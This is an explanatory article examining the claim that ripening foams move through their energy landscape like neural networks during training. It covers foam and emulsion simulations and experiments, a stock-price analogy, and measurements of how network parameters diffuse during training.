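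Even at the top of this range, a pair of overlapping bubbles relaxes a thousand times faster than it ripens. Drag still matters because the Deborah number uses the relaxation time of a typical contact, and the foam relaxes much more slowly in some directions of configuration space. Relaxing in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ takes a time of about $\xi/\lambda$, which is very long where the energy landscape is nearly flat. Packings just above jamming have many such directions, in which large groups of bubbles move together with little change in energy. The foam can therefore lag far behind its energy minimum even though each pair of bubbles responds quickly.

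### Bursts at low drag, smooth motion at high drag

When $\xi$ was 0.001 or less, the foam's energy changed in abrupt bursts. Most changes were small but a few were very large, giving a heavy-tailed distribution. The 2023 talk *The emergence of soft-glassy dynamics in foams* also reported a heavy-tailed distribution of the distances individual bubbles moved. With stronger drag, the bursts disappeared and the distribution of energy changes was closer to a bell curve.

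The number of contacts per bubble shows why. Frictionless spheres in three dimensions jam when each touches six others on average. At low drag, the average stayed relatively close to six, as expected near an energy minimum. At high drag, both the average and the energy were higher, because ripening moved the minimum before the bubbles had stopped overlapping. The foam passed over small barriers in the energy landscape without settling into the local minima between them.

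Penn Engineering's statement that the bubbles never settle fits the high-drag foam better than the low-drag one. At the lowest drag, the foam nearly comes to rest in one shallow minimum after another, staying in each until ripening destabilises it.

Both the bursts and their disappearance can also occur without ripening. In *Bubble-Scale Model of Foam Mechanics* (1997), Durian found avalanches in a simulated foam that was sheared instead of ripened. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues point to later two-dimensional simulations in which avalanches appear only when the shearing is slow enough. Crowded systems often respond to a slow push in bursts, so bursts in a foam are weak evidence of any special connection with neural networks.

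### The shape of the path

In the low-drag runs, the squared straight-line distance between two points on the foam's path grew as the path length to the power of 1.38 over large distances. Dividing 2 by 1.38 gives a fractal dimension of about 1.45, which means the foam has to travel about 2.7 times as far along its path to end up twice as far away in configuration space. Over short distances, the path was nearly straight. The fractal dimension and the other measurements above come from the 2023 preprint, and the abstract of the 2025 paper doesn't give a fractal dimension.

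The bubbles' mean squared displacement in ordinary space had much the same form, ballistic over short times and super-diffusive over longer ones. The path in configuration space is made up of the same displacements, so this is not independent evidence. The exponents differ slightly because the team calculated the mean squared displacement only for bubbles that survived to the end of a run.

At high drag the path was almost straight throughout. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues suggested that strong drag may lift the foam above the finer details of the terrain, so that it takes a straighter route, or that the path may still be fractal, but only over distances longer than the simulation covered. The high-drag runs were the least suited to testing this because they were also the shortest. The team stopped a run when bubbles had grown so large that two of them overlapped in more than one place,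 which happened much sooner at high drag.

Ripening changes the energy landscape as the foam moves through it, so the foam's path reflects both the landscape's shape and these changes. The path's fractal dimension of 1.45 describes the combined result.

### Measuring stiffness without shaking the foam

The direct way to measure rheology is to shake a material at different frequencies and record how strongly it resists, but the low frequencies take a very long time to compute for a simulated foam. The team instead used the motion that ripening already produces. They treated each bubble as a probe in a uniform material made up of all the other bubbles, and compared the fluctuating stress on the bubble with the distance it moved. In a stiff material, large stresses go with small movements.

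They then fitted a formula for the creep compliance $J(t)$, which is how far a material has deformed at time $t$ after someone applies a constant unit of stress:

$$J(t) = \frac{1}{G_\infty}\left\{1 + k\left[\left(1 + \frac{t}{\tau_0}\right)^{\beta} - 1\right]\right\}$$

$G_\infty$ is the stiffness against very sudden pushes, and $\beta$ is the exponent of the power law. In the preprint, $\beta$ was between about 0.15 and 0.2 at every level of drag with enough data. At those values, shaking the foam ten times faster makes it only 1.4 to 1.6 times as stiff. Hwang and colleagues had found similar exponents without drag, and some experiments had also yielded similar values.

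The formula assumes a power law, so finding one is less of a discovery than it sounds. The main check was to fit the Maxwell model, which represents a material as a spring and a piston in series and has a single relaxation time, and it fitted considerably worse. This rules out that model, but other slowly bending curves might fit as well as a power law over the same range. The team also left out a term for flow at long times, which some experiments require, because their foam showed no sign of such flow.

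The exponent hardly changed with drag, which surprised the researchers. This is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 explanation, because if the power law came directly from the fractal path, one would expect the exponent to change when drag straightened the path. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues proposed that the landscape must also be fractal at higher energies, not just near the minima. The soft glassy rheology model fits the same exponents if $x$ is between 1.15 and 1.2, so arguing against traps required a different kind of test.

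### Scrambling the bubbles

Experimenters had known since the 1990s that a strongly deformed foam takes a surprisingly long time to return to its normal behaviour. The usual explanation was that the deformation traps the foam until ripening frees it. A simulation can test this explanation by disturbing a foam far more violently than a laboratory experiment can.

Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues interrupted a drag-free run at time 400. They kept each bubble's radius but moved the bubble to a random position. A program then moved the bubbles downhill in energy to the first minimum it reached. They repeated this about 100 times from the same foam, with new random positions each time, and compared the results with ten separately started foams of the same age.

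The scrambled foams returned to normal immediately. Their average numbers of contacts per bubble formed a bell curve that overlapped well with the range for the ten undisturbed foams. As the foams ripened further, their contact numbers fluctuated over timescales similar to those before scrambling. The square of the average bubble radius continued to grow linearly with time, as it does in a steadily ripening foam, but at a different rate.

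With drag, recovery was slow, and more drag made it slower. The average number of contacts first fell below its normal value and then climbed back. This process took much longer than a single contact takes to relax. The researchers attributed the delay to the many different distances the bubbles had to cover to reach a minimum.

In the 2025 paper, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues describe the perturbed foam as "kinetically rather than energetically trapped", meaning that it moves slowly even though no energy barrier blocks its way. It is like a marble creeping down an open slope through honey, which would reach the bottom quickly in water. An energetically trapped marble would sit in a hollow on the slope until something lifted it over the rim, even in a thinner liquid.

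The test without drag is stronger evidence for this than the slow recovery with drag. If ripening is negligible, the equation of motion gives the same path for any value of $\xi$, and halving $\xi$ halves the time, so any purely downhill recovery would speed up in proportion. In the test without drag, however, the first minimum could have been unusual, with too many contacts or too much energy. The foam would then have stayed there until ripening freed it, as the older explanation predicted. Instead, the first minimum was typical of an undisturbed foam.

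A well-annealed glass, by contrast, has had time to reach some of the deeper valleys of its landscape. Scrambling its atoms and cooling them instantly would leave it in a much shallower valley, and it would need a long time to get back. A ripening foam has made no such progress toward deeper valleys, so *The emergence of soft-glassy dynamics in foams* interprets its instant recovery as a sign of "little to no self organization".

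The test has weaknesses. The comparison relies mainly on the average number of contacts, and two foams can have the same average while differing in other ways. All the scrambles also started from the same foam. In a laboratory experiment, shearing a foam leaves many bubbles beside their old neighbours, so a real foam might get stuck in arrangements that a randomly scrambled one avoids. FIRE, the program that found the minima, gives the bubbles artificial momentum, so it may reach a different minimum from the one steepest descent would have found.

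### From hopping to continuous descent

The researchers changed their minds about the level of drag at which the fractal motion occurs. In the 2023 preprint, it occurred at low drag. The energy minima were clustered along a winding path, and a foam with little drag moved from each minimum to the next as ripening destabilised them. At high drag, the foam followed a straighter path alongside the cluster, at a higher energy.

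By March 2024, Crocker and colleagues had described a different kind of motion. They reported that over a wide range of intermediate drag, the foam moves continuously across terrain with no energy minima, and its path is still fractal. The 2025 abstract includes both kinds of motion. At the lowest viscosities, the foam shifts abruptly between shallow minima. At higher viscosities, it moves continuously, at a higher average energy, along a "tortuous, fractal path".

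A path can wind without any minima to stop in, just as a river that always runs downhill bends where the slope of the land changes direction. The later version is also consistent with the preprint's second interpretation, that higher drag pushes the fractal behaviour out to longer distances. It would help explain the rheology too, since the exponent stayed the same when the foam rose above its minima.

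The change makes the foam more like a neural network. A continuous, winding descent is closer to how people describe training than waiting in one minimum and then dropping into another, which closely resembles the traditional picture of a glass. In the 2023 version, the foam that moved continuously also went nearly straight, so it would have matched a super-diffusive network poorly. The parallel Penn announced in 2026 relies on the later interpretation.

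Drag keeps the foam above the minima, and ripening alters the valleys before the foam can get deep into them. This is also a plausible reason why the foam's terrain should be flatter and smoother than that of a well-annealed glass. But the abstract does not quantify "flatter", and the preprint does not break down its sharpness range of 1 to 10 by drag or include a simulated glass for comparison. These figures are not enough to determine whether a foam's terrain is as flat as a network's.

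### What the simulated foam leaves out

The simplified drag law matters most in the high-drag regime, where the new interpretation also applies. In the simulation, every bubble drags against a fixed background, so ten bubbles that move together meet as much resistance as ten that move separately at the same speed. In Durian's original model, neighbours that move together don't rub against one another. Under that rule, which the preprint doesn't test, large groups of bubbles could relax much faster, and a foam might need far more drag to stay above its minima.

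Treating the bubbles as round raises a similar problem. When two real bubbles press together, each one flattens at the contact and bulges elsewhere, which pushes on its other neighbours. The model leaves out this effect and adds up the energy of each overlap separately. This approximation is reasonable when the overlaps are slight, but high drag raises the energy and makes the bubbles overlap more.

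All the runs also started with the same proportion of liquid, 25%, although Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues expect the effect of drag to depend on how close a foam is to jamming. A foam of a thousand bubbles is small, and it has fewer as the smaller bubbles vanish. In Durian's sheared foam, the size of the largest avalanches did not depend on the size of the system, so a small sample may be enough to study bursts. It is harder to show that a path is fractal, because the same scaling has to hold over a wide range of distances, and runs of small foams end sooner.

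The preprint also appears to contain an error in how it applies its results to real foam. It states that the Deborah number grows as the cube of the average bubble radius, so an ageing foam should move towards the high-drag regime. But it also assumes that the drag $\xi$ is proportional to the radius, the energy scale $\epsilon$ is proportional to the radius squared, and $\alpha_1$ is constant. On those assumptions, doubling the radius halves $\xi\alpha_1/\epsilon$. An old foam should then move in more abrupt bursts than a young one, the opposite of what the preprint suggests.

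The reported simulations contain no neural network, so they cover only the foam side of the comparison with deep learning. They show a continuous and apparently fractal descent, using model bubbles that are simpler than real ones. They also contain no random kicks, so they do not test the toy model that Crocker presented in 2026.

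## What experiments on real foams and emulsions show

Physicists have known since at least 1991 that the bubbles in a foam move. Penn Engineering nevertheless opens its announcement by saying that for decades scientists believed the bubbles were "trapped in static, disordered configurations", like the atoms in glass. Physicists did compare foams with glass, and some still do.

### Shaving cream under a laser

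Shaving cream looks white and opaque because its many bubbles scatter light. Durian, Weitz and Pine (1991), in *Scaling Behavior in Shaving Cream*, used this scattering to measure the bubbles' size and movement. They sealed Gillette Foamy in glass cells 3 to 10 millimetres thick and shone a laser into it. Larger bubbles let more light through, so they could work out the average bubble size from the brightness on the far side. Any movement inside the foam changed the light's path and made its intensity flicker, and the speed of the flicker showed how often bubbles rearranged.

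After about 20 minutes, the average diameter was growing as time to the power of 0.45, close to the square root that theory predicts for tightly packed bubbles. Occasionally, several neighbouring bubbles suddenly moved by a large fraction of their diameter. Durian and colleagues proposed that ripening builds up local stress until it crosses a threshold and the bubbles rearrange. The rate of these events in a given volume fell as the inverse square of the foam's age, so a foam twice as old had a quarter as many. The data in *Diffusing-wave spectroscopy of a flowing foam* (1994) fit this explanation, with more frequent rearrangements when the shaving cream was flowing.

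### Why a foam creeps

A foam under a small, steady stress slowly deforms, even if the stress is far too weak to make it flow outright. Experiments on three-dimensional foams had yielded a formula for the rate of this creep:

$$\dot{\gamma} = \frac{R V \sigma}{G}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stress, $G$ is the foam's stiffness, $R$ is the number of rearrangements per second per unit volume, and $V$ is a volume proportional to that of an average bubble. The proposed explanation was that a small cluster of bubbles briefly loses its rigidity while it rearranges, so the whole foam deforms slightly in the direction of the stress.

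No experimenter had seen these individual steps because they were too small for existing instruments to detect. In 2005, Sébastien Vincent-Bonnieu, Reinhard Höhler and Sylvie Cohen-Addad looked for them in a computer simulation of a flat, dry foam of 400 bubbles (*Slow viscoelastic relaxation and aging in aqueous foam*). The foam deformed in abrupt steps, each coinciding with a switch of neighbours caused by ripening. The steps contributed about ten times as much creep as the gradual changes between them. The creep rate also rose in proportion to the rate of rearrangements, as the formula from the laboratory predicts.

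The three physicists concluded that the slow dynamics of foams differ fundamentally from those of soft glasses. Crocker also rejected the comparison with glass in his 2024 talk, almost two decades later, but for a different reason. In the physicists' simulation, rearrangements were statistically independent unless the stress was nearly high enough to make the foam flow. A single timescale, the average wait between rearrangements, governed the creep, while the Penn group's power-law rheology involves a wide range of timescales.

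Researchers already knew about the constant reorganisation described in Penn's announcement, and they knew what caused it. The Penn group added a way to describe the motion of all the bubbles as a single path and to measure the path's shape. Its 2025 claim that no energy barriers hold a disturbed foam in place was also new, and is much more specific than the claim that bubbles move.

### Tracking droplets in a transparent emulsion

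The Penn researchers needed to see inside their material to measure such a path in the laboratory, so they used an emulsion, in which oil droplets replace gas bubbles. The droplets ripen as bubbles do, and the emulsion is transparent if made with the right liquids.

For *Experimental observations of fractal landscape dynamics in a dense emulsion*, Rodríguez-Cruz, Molaei and colleagues (2023) suspended droplets of two mixed oils in a mixture of formamide and water that bends light by the same amount. They also matched the densities of the droplets and the surrounding liquid to about one part in a thousand, so the droplets barely rose or sank. Droplets filled about 80% of the volume, which gave the emulsion the consistency of mayonnaise. A dye made the surrounding liquid glow under a confocal microscope, which images one thin slice at a time. Software calculated each droplet's position and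 radius from a stack of these slices.

The team let the emulsion age for seven hours, until the droplets moved slowly enough to follow. It then analysed 150 minutes of three-dimensional scans, taken every two minutes. The 775 tracked droplets had an average radius of 4.2 micrometres, which grew by about 8% during that time.

The researchers left out vertical positions because they were less accurate than horizontal ones, and assumed that the droplets moved the same way in every direction. With two coordinates for each of 775 droplets, the configuration space had 1,550 dimensions. The researchers traced the path by joining the points from successive scans, which requires no knowledge of the forces between droplets or of the emulsion's energy.

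Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues then found the path's fractal dimension by the same method as in the drag simulations. The squared distance grew as the path length to the power of 1.41, which gives a dimension of 1.42 ± 0.03. A simulation of the emulsion without drag gave almost the same result. The droplets' mean squared displacement grew as time to the power of 1.38, but as in the simulations, this is not independent evidence.

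The emulsion's droplets were almost motionless except during sudden avalanches, and the researchers say the emulsion spent most of its time at rest in an energy minimum. It did not "flow ceaselessly", as Penn Engineering says foams do. Ripening also almost stopped 10 to 11 hours after the researchers made the emulsion, perhaps because the surfactant in the liquid had become more concentrated.

### Correcting for measurement error

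An error of 0.03 micrometres per coordinate is tiny compared with a droplet, but it adds up over 1,550 coordinates. If no droplet moved between two scans, the squared change in each coordinate would still average 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 square micrometres, for a total of about 2.8. An avalanche in which ten droplets each moved half a micrometre would add only 2.5 square micrometres.

The researchers therefore ignored any coordinate that changed by less than 0.12 micrometres, four times the measurement error. This discards little real motion because a few droplets account for most of the distance in a large rearrangement, whereas error affects every coordinate equally.

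To test the cut-off, the researchers took error-free positions from the simulation and added random errors of the same size as those in the experiment. The errors distorted the results, and applying the cut-off brought the results close to their original values. But the researchers had also chosen the cut-off because it worked best on simulated data. If real droplets make more small movements than simulated ones, the cut-off would remove some of that difference and make the experiment and simulation appear to match better than they do.

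Measurement error has little effect on the fractal dimension, since even the uncorrected data depart only slightly from the power law, and only at short distances. But it can hide small avalanches completely.

### From the path to the stiffness

The fractal dimension $D$ also led to a prediction about the emulsion's stiffness. Suppose that the stress on a droplet wanders like an ordinary random walk, so its squared change grows in proportion to time. Suppose also that the material deforms under a constant stress as time to the power of $\beta$. The droplet's squared displacement should then grow as time to the power of $1 + 2\beta$. On the fractal path it grows as time to the power of $2/D$, so

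$$\beta = \frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{2}$$

With $D = 1.42$, $\beta$ should be 0.20. The team tested emulsions of the same age in a rheometer, a machine that twists a sample and measures its resistance, and found $\beta = 0.19 \pm 0.03$. This was a direct measurement of stiffness, unlike the estimate from the drag simulations, and it is among the best evidence for the group's account.

Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that the fractal path explains the power-law stiffness, but the formula doesn't establish which causes the other. If a material had power-law stiffness for some other reason, randomly wandering stresses would still make its droplets super-diffuse. The researchers could not measure those stresses in the emulsion, and they also use the match between the two numbers as evidence that the stresses wander randomly. That one match is not enough to establish both conclusions.

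### Avalanches and energy minima

To measure avalanches, the team counted how many droplets moved more than 0.33 micrometres between scans. The probability of a given count fell as the count to the power of −1.4, so avalanches of two droplets were about 25 times as common as avalanches of 20. If the droplets had moved independently, most counts would have been close to the average. The simulation showed a similar power law in the distances between successive energy minima.

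This is hard to reconcile with the work on shaving cream. Durian and colleagues found that rearrangements had a well-defined average size, about ten bubble diameters, and argued that a broad range of sizes would have produced a different pattern of flicker. Their foam contained only 8% liquid, compared with about 20% in the emulsion, which may explain the difference. They also inferred the size of the rearrangements from a model of how light scatters, while the Penn group watched individual droplets.

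The emulsion's path through configuration space did not point in random directions, and Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the valleys in the energy landscape. However, they got very similar results from 775 independent random numbers with the same heavy-tailed distribution as the droplets' movements. A few droplets that move much farther than the rest are therefore enough to produce the pattern, even without valleys.

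Tracking gives positions but no energies, so the experiment cannot show how flat the energy landscape is. The researchers treated each scan as an energy minimum because the emulsion was usually at rest, and they inferred from the distances between scans that the minima form fractal clusters. The experiment also tests only the low-drag behaviour, in which the material hops between minima. The evidence for continuous descent at higher drag comes only from simulations, and the 2023 article lists the effect of viscosity as future work.

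### The same analysis applied to share prices

In an earlier, broader version of the study, *Fractal landscape dynamics in dense emulsions and stock prices* (October 2022), Rodríguez-Cruz, Molaei and colleagues applied the same measurements to 304 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They converted daily closing prices from 2007 to 2016 to logarithms, removed the overall movement of the market, and then treated each company's price as if it were a droplet's coordinate.

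| | Emulsion | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Moving parts | 775 droplets | 304 companies |
| Fractal dimension of the path | 1.42 | 1.96 |
| Growth of mean squared displacement | Time to the power of 1.38 | In proportion to time |
| Tail parameter (2 for a bell curve, lower for heavier tails) | About 1.4 at its lowest | 1.31 over one day |
| Avalanche exponent | −1.4 | −1.6 |

The tails and avalanches are similar, but the paths are not. Share prices trace a path with a fractal dimension of 1.96, almost exactly that of an ordinary random walk, and show no super-diffusion. The paper's sensible explanation is that if prices tended to keep moving in the same direction, traders would profit from the pattern until it disappeared.

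They nevertheless concluded that the results "confirm our hypothesis" that prices move on a fractal "value landscape". In their account, trading moves the market uphill, toward higher total value, and slow economic changes correspond to ripening in a foam. But nobody has written a function for the landscape's height, and the preprint doesn't simulate a market climbing it.

Much simpler processes can produce several of the same statistics. Suppose 304 prices move independently, but news makes all of them more volatile on some days. If 1% of companies make a large move on a calm day and 10% do so on a turbulent one, the number of large moves rises from about 3 to about 30. The combined price changes have heavier tails than a bell curve, and the path is still a random walk. This model wouldn't match every measurement in the preprint, but it produces bursts without any landscape or interaction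 between companies. The authors point out that outside shocks make market volatility cluster, which did not happen in their undisturbed emulsion.

The argument is much stronger for droplets than for share prices because the droplets' energy formula is known, at least approximately. A simulation can start from that formula and ripening, then predict how the droplets move. For share prices, the authors inferred from the statistics that a landscape must exist. They reached the same conclusion for a path of dimension 1.42 and for one that was almost a pure random walk, so the conclusion is weak evidence about the cause.

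The 2022 preprint listed neural networks, the stock market and perhaps the protein scaffolding of cells among systems that might share "a deep mathematical origin". The version that *Soft Matter* published in August 2023 omitted the share prices, although Rodríguez-Cruz's doctoral thesis, *A fractal landscape dynamics approach to understanding particle motion* (2024), kept them. The article still mentions neural networks and suggests that the method could help explain deep learning. The Penn group therefore had this comparison in mind at least three years before the announcement, initially as one of several. The comparison with neural networks is easier to test than the one with share prices because engineers know a network's loss function exactly.

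### Foams with a stiffer liquid

Researchers in France, Italy and Austria have measured super-diffusion in a real foam, and they explain it differently. Guidolin, Rio and colleagues (2024), in *Anomalous relaxation of coarsening foams with viscoelastic continuous phase*, whipped air into emulsions and photographed the top layer of bubbles through a glass plate. Raising the share of oil in the emulsion from 65% to 80% made the material between the bubbles about ten times as stiff.

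In the softest foam, the bubbles' mean squared displacement grew as time to the power of roughly 1.35, close to the 1.38 of Penn's emulsion. The bubbles moved in one direction for about a bubble's width before rearrangements changed their course. As the material between the bubbles became stiffer, the exponent rose towards 2, the value for motion in a straight line. The bubbles' typical speed stayed proportional to their growth rate, as expected if ripening drives the motion.

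These results support the Penn group's measurements more than its explanation. Guidolin and colleagues also start from the similarity between jammed materials and glass, but they attribute the motion to internal stresses, which build up as bubbles change size and push the surrounding bubbles in a steady direction. This explanation does not require a fractal energy landscape. Their data do not rule one out, however, because stresses in a material are also slopes of its energy.

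A companion study from the same team, *Matrix viscoelasticity decouples bubble growth and dynamics in coarsening foams* (2024), shows that the rate of ripening alone does not predict the bubbles' motion. Bubbles grew equally fast in soft and stiff emulsions, but in the stiff ones they could grow without switching neighbours, because the material between them could bear more stress before it gave way. The Penn model has only a simple liquid between its bubbles, so it would need an extra energy term to describe these foams.

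Guidolin and colleagues disagree with the Penn group about how strongly the movement of a bubble or droplet depends on its size. In Penn's emulsion, a droplet half as wide had about twice the mean squared displacement. Guidolin and colleagues found only a weak dependence on size and called their data "not compatible" with Penn's result. The Penn group uses the dependence it measured as evidence that the emulsion acts on each droplet like a uniform material, which it also assumed when it estimated stiffness in the drag simulations. If that assumption fails in real foams, the method could give the wrong stiffness there, even if the path is fractal. Differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement, including the amount of liquid and the material between the bubbles or droplets.

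### Stress around a single rearrangement

Light scattering and microscopes show how bubbles move, but not how much stress they bear. Schott, Dollet and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale stress dynamics in sheared liquid foams revealed by tomo-rheoscopy*, measured both. They made eight foams that hardly ripened, sheared them slowly between two plates, and took a three-dimensional X-ray image every three seconds. Surface tension links a bubble's shape to the stress on it, so they could calculate the stress on each of up to 100,000 bubbles. The sum of these stresses agreed well with the force on the plates.

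Just before two bubbles lost contact in a rearrangement, the stress on them was on average 20% above the yield stress, the level at which the whole foam begins to flow. Afterwards, it fell to 40% below the yield stress. The rearrangement also changed the stress farther away, raising it in some directions and lowering it in others, as it would in an elastic solid.

The heavy tails in Penn's data could also arise without a fractal landscape. In one group of existing models, each rearrangement distorts the material around it, and the displacement shrinks with the square of the distance. Many bubbles therefore move slightly and a few move a lot, which gives a heavy-tailed distribution. Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues rejected the simplest version because it predicts a tail parameter of 1.5, while the parameter they measured varied with the time between measurements. They accepted that more complicated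 versions might fit. The X-ray images confirm that rearrangements in real foams have such long-range elastic effects, so this explanation is still plausible. The images do not test the fractal path, because Schott and colleagues drove the foam by shearing it and did not reconstruct its path.

### When a foam does not ripen

If ripening keeps a foam moving, a foam without ripening should come to rest. *Stress Relaxation Driven by Elementary Plastic Events in Non-Ageing Liquid Foams* (Schott, Dollet and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) confirms this. The researchers sheared similar foams for eight minutes, stopped, and watched for another minute. The rearrangements died away, and the stress fell towards a constant value, usually below the yield stress but above zero.

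The result supports the Penn group's view that ripening drives the motion. The announcement's statement that bubbles never settle therefore applies only to foams that ripen. The remaining stress also means that the foam stopped in a local minimum of its energy landscape, above its lowest possible energy, so real foams have minima that can hold them once ripening stops.

The speed of relaxation in the X-ray experiment is a problem for a broader version of the Penn account. In the Penn group's simulations with drag, a scrambled foam recovered its normal number of contacts much more slowly than a single contact relaxes. In the X-ray experiment, stress and contact numbers recovered exponentially, with a time constant only about 1.5 times the duration of one rearrangement, which was 8 to 12 seconds. Schott and colleagues found no sign of long cascades in which one rearrangement triggers another.

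The two tests are not equivalent, because slow shearing disturbs a foam far less than moving every bubble to a random position, and the real foams contained 8% to 22% liquid, compared with 25% in the simulation. Other soft materials do relax slowly after shearing. When Schott and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on a different jammed material, they found that the relaxation followed a power law instead of an exponential. A closer test of the Penn group's claim would be to disturb a ripening foam much more violently, then repeat the experiment with a more viscous liquid to see whether recovery slows in proportion to the viscosity.

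## How neural networks move during training

A computer can record every parameter of a network at any step of training, so networks are much easier to track than droplets under a microscope. Physicists were doing this by 2018 to learn whether networks behave like glass. They and later researchers measured most of the same quantities as the Penn group, though seldom all in one network.

### Ageing, and how it ends

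A glass moves more slowly as it gets older, which physicists call ageing. A change that takes an hour when the glass is a day old may take several hours when it is a week old. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) looked for ageing in four image classifiers with about 60,000 to 300 million parameters. They trained the networks by plain SGD at a fixed learning rate, in most cases continuing long after the network had learned every training image. They compared the networks with the three-spin model, a mathematical glass in which every group of three variables interacts with a random strength.

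The loss hardly changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so steps 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it about as much as steps 10,000 to 100,000. During this descent the networks aged, somewhat as the glass did. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. After a correction for the changing strength of the gradient noise, a network then moved equally fast however long it had been training, and its squared displacement grew roughly in proportion to time, as in ordinary diffusion. The largest modern design tested, an 18-layer network, did not get far enough to show this final stage clearly.

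The model glass kept ageing, and its energy levelled off well above the lowest possible value. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that barriers did not cause the networks to slow down. A more likely cause was the growing number of almost flat directions in the loss landscape. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in about one step along a direction with curvature 10, but needs about 10,000 steps where the curvature is 0.001.

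The Penn group explains the slow recovery of a scrambled foam in much the same way, and Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues argue that foam mechanics therefore has a different physical origin from glass mechanics. But the three-spin glass also slows down at first because of nearly flat directions, without crossing any barriers. Foams and networks therefore share this kind of slow motion with at least one glass, although the networks, unlike that glass, reach the bottom of their landscape.

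How a network moves during training depends on its size. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut one network's hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10, its loss got stuck above zero and its displacement looked like that of a glass. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* later found a jamming-like transition between networks with too few parameters and those with more than enough, using the same standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs.

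### From super-diffusion to sub-diffusion

*Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (Chen, Qu and Gong, 2021) provided the exponents needed for a comparison with foam. Chen and colleagues studied image classifiers with 14 to 110 layers. Their main example was a 14-layer network trained on small photographs for about 24,000 steps. They measured its squared displacement within windows of 1,000 steps. Early in training, the displacement was super-diffusive over all but the shortest intervals. The exponent then gradually fell, reaching 0.78 after about 21,000 steps. An exponent below 1, which physicists call sub-diffusion, means that the network tends to undo part of its own movement. Training ten times as long did not change this.

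Chen and colleagues used the same method that the Penn group used for foam and found that the fractal dimension of the network's path ranged from 1.32 to 2.67, with the highest value late in training. The values for the simulated foam (1.45) and the emulsion (1.42) are near the lower end of this range. A path with a dimension of 2.67 is more tangled than a random walk.

The overlap looks less impressive given how each path changes with distance. A foam's path is nearly straight over short distances and winds over longer ones, whereas the network's early path winds over short distances and is straighter over long ones.

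The network's behaviour has a simple possible explanation, which is steady downhill movement with some random jitter on top. If a point drifts a distance $v$ in the same direction at every step and also takes a random step of typical size $\sigma$, its mean squared displacement after $n$ steps is

$$\langle \Delta^2 \rangle = \sigma^2 n + v^2 n^2$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.1. After 10 steps, the total is 11, nearly all of it from jitter, and the exponent is about 1.1. After 100 steps, the two terms are equal and the exponent is 1.5. After 1,000 steps, the total is 11,000, most of it from drift, and the exponent is about 1.9. A researcher who fitted a single power law around the middle of this range would report super-diffusion, even though the motion has no fractal path or unusually large jumps.

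When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.001, they found an early exponent of 2, the value for a straight line. This matches the Penn simulations, because a low learning rate corresponds to strong drag, and the foam's path was almost straight when drag was strong. However, any point that moves slowly down a smooth slope would also follow an almost straight path.

The researchers' explanation is that the loss landscape is fractal-like. They compared the losses at pairs of points along the network's path. Early in training, the mean squared difference in loss grew as the distance between the points to the power of 1.8, and late in training it hardly grew with distance. They interpret the change as a move from rough terrain to flatter terrain. But on an even slope the power would be 2, because doubling the distance doubles the difference in loss and so quadruples its square. A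 power of 1.8 is close to 2, so it doesn't show that the early terrain was very rough.

### Movement after the learning is done

A network can keep moving after it has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five well-known image classifiers that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each step stayed almost the same size, and the networks kept getting farther from where they had started. Their squared displacement followed a power law, with an exponent that depended on the training settings.

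To explain this, Kunin and colleagues treated the network as a particle in a bowl with random forces acting on it. With momentum, the particle swings back and forth in steep directions, so its movements largely cancel. In gentle directions it keeps going the same way for longer, which raises the exponent. If one ignores weight decay, a small extra pull towards zero, the boundary between the two kinds of motion is at a curvature of

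$$\lambda_c = \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{2\eta(1+\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum setting and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With their default values of 0.9 and 0.0001, the boundary is at about 26. A learning rate ten times higher moves it down to 2.6, so more directions swing. The theory therefore predicts that a higher learning rate should lower the exponent, and the experiments confirmed this. The theory also accurately predicted the size of the steps for a range of settings, after the researchers had estimated one unknown quantity from a single run.

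A network does not have to keep moving, though. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which slows the movement. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured this effect in a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The name is unrelated to how the model's parameters move. After 400,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the parameters still moved about 68 units every 1,000 steps. When the learning rate was gradually reduced, they moved only 0.85 units.

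A foam comes to rest when ripening stops, so both systems need something to keep them moving. A lower learning rate corresponds to stronger drag in the foam, not to slower ripening. Stronger drag keeps a ripening foam at a higher energy, whereas a lower learning rate reduces the jitter in a network, which usually lets the loss fall a little further.

### Language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extended these measurements to language models. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) examined Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They measured how the parameters of five models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters each, moved between training steps 120,000 and 130,000. The exponents for squared displacement were between 0.83 and 1.1, close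 to the value for ordinary diffusion. This corresponds to a path with a fractal dimension of about 2, far more winding than the foam's.

The models' outputs moved much less than their parameters. Kishino and colleagues calculated the probability that each saved copy assigned to each of 10,000 texts and treated the results as coordinates. In that space, the exponents were only 0.15 to 0.33. If a model trains for ten times as long, the squared displacement of its parameters grows about 7 to 13 times, while that of its outputs grows only 1.4 to 2.1 times. One reason may be that many different sets of parameters produce the same outputs. For example, two neurons can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing what the model writes.

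Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far Pythia and a newer model, Olmo 3, moved during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Distance grew as the number of steps to the power of 0.35 to 0.42. The exponent for squared distance, the usual measure, is twice that, 0.70 to 0.84. Ordinary diffusion has an exponent of 1, so the movement was sub-diffusive. A simple model of random noise in a fixed bowl accounted for only part of the difference.

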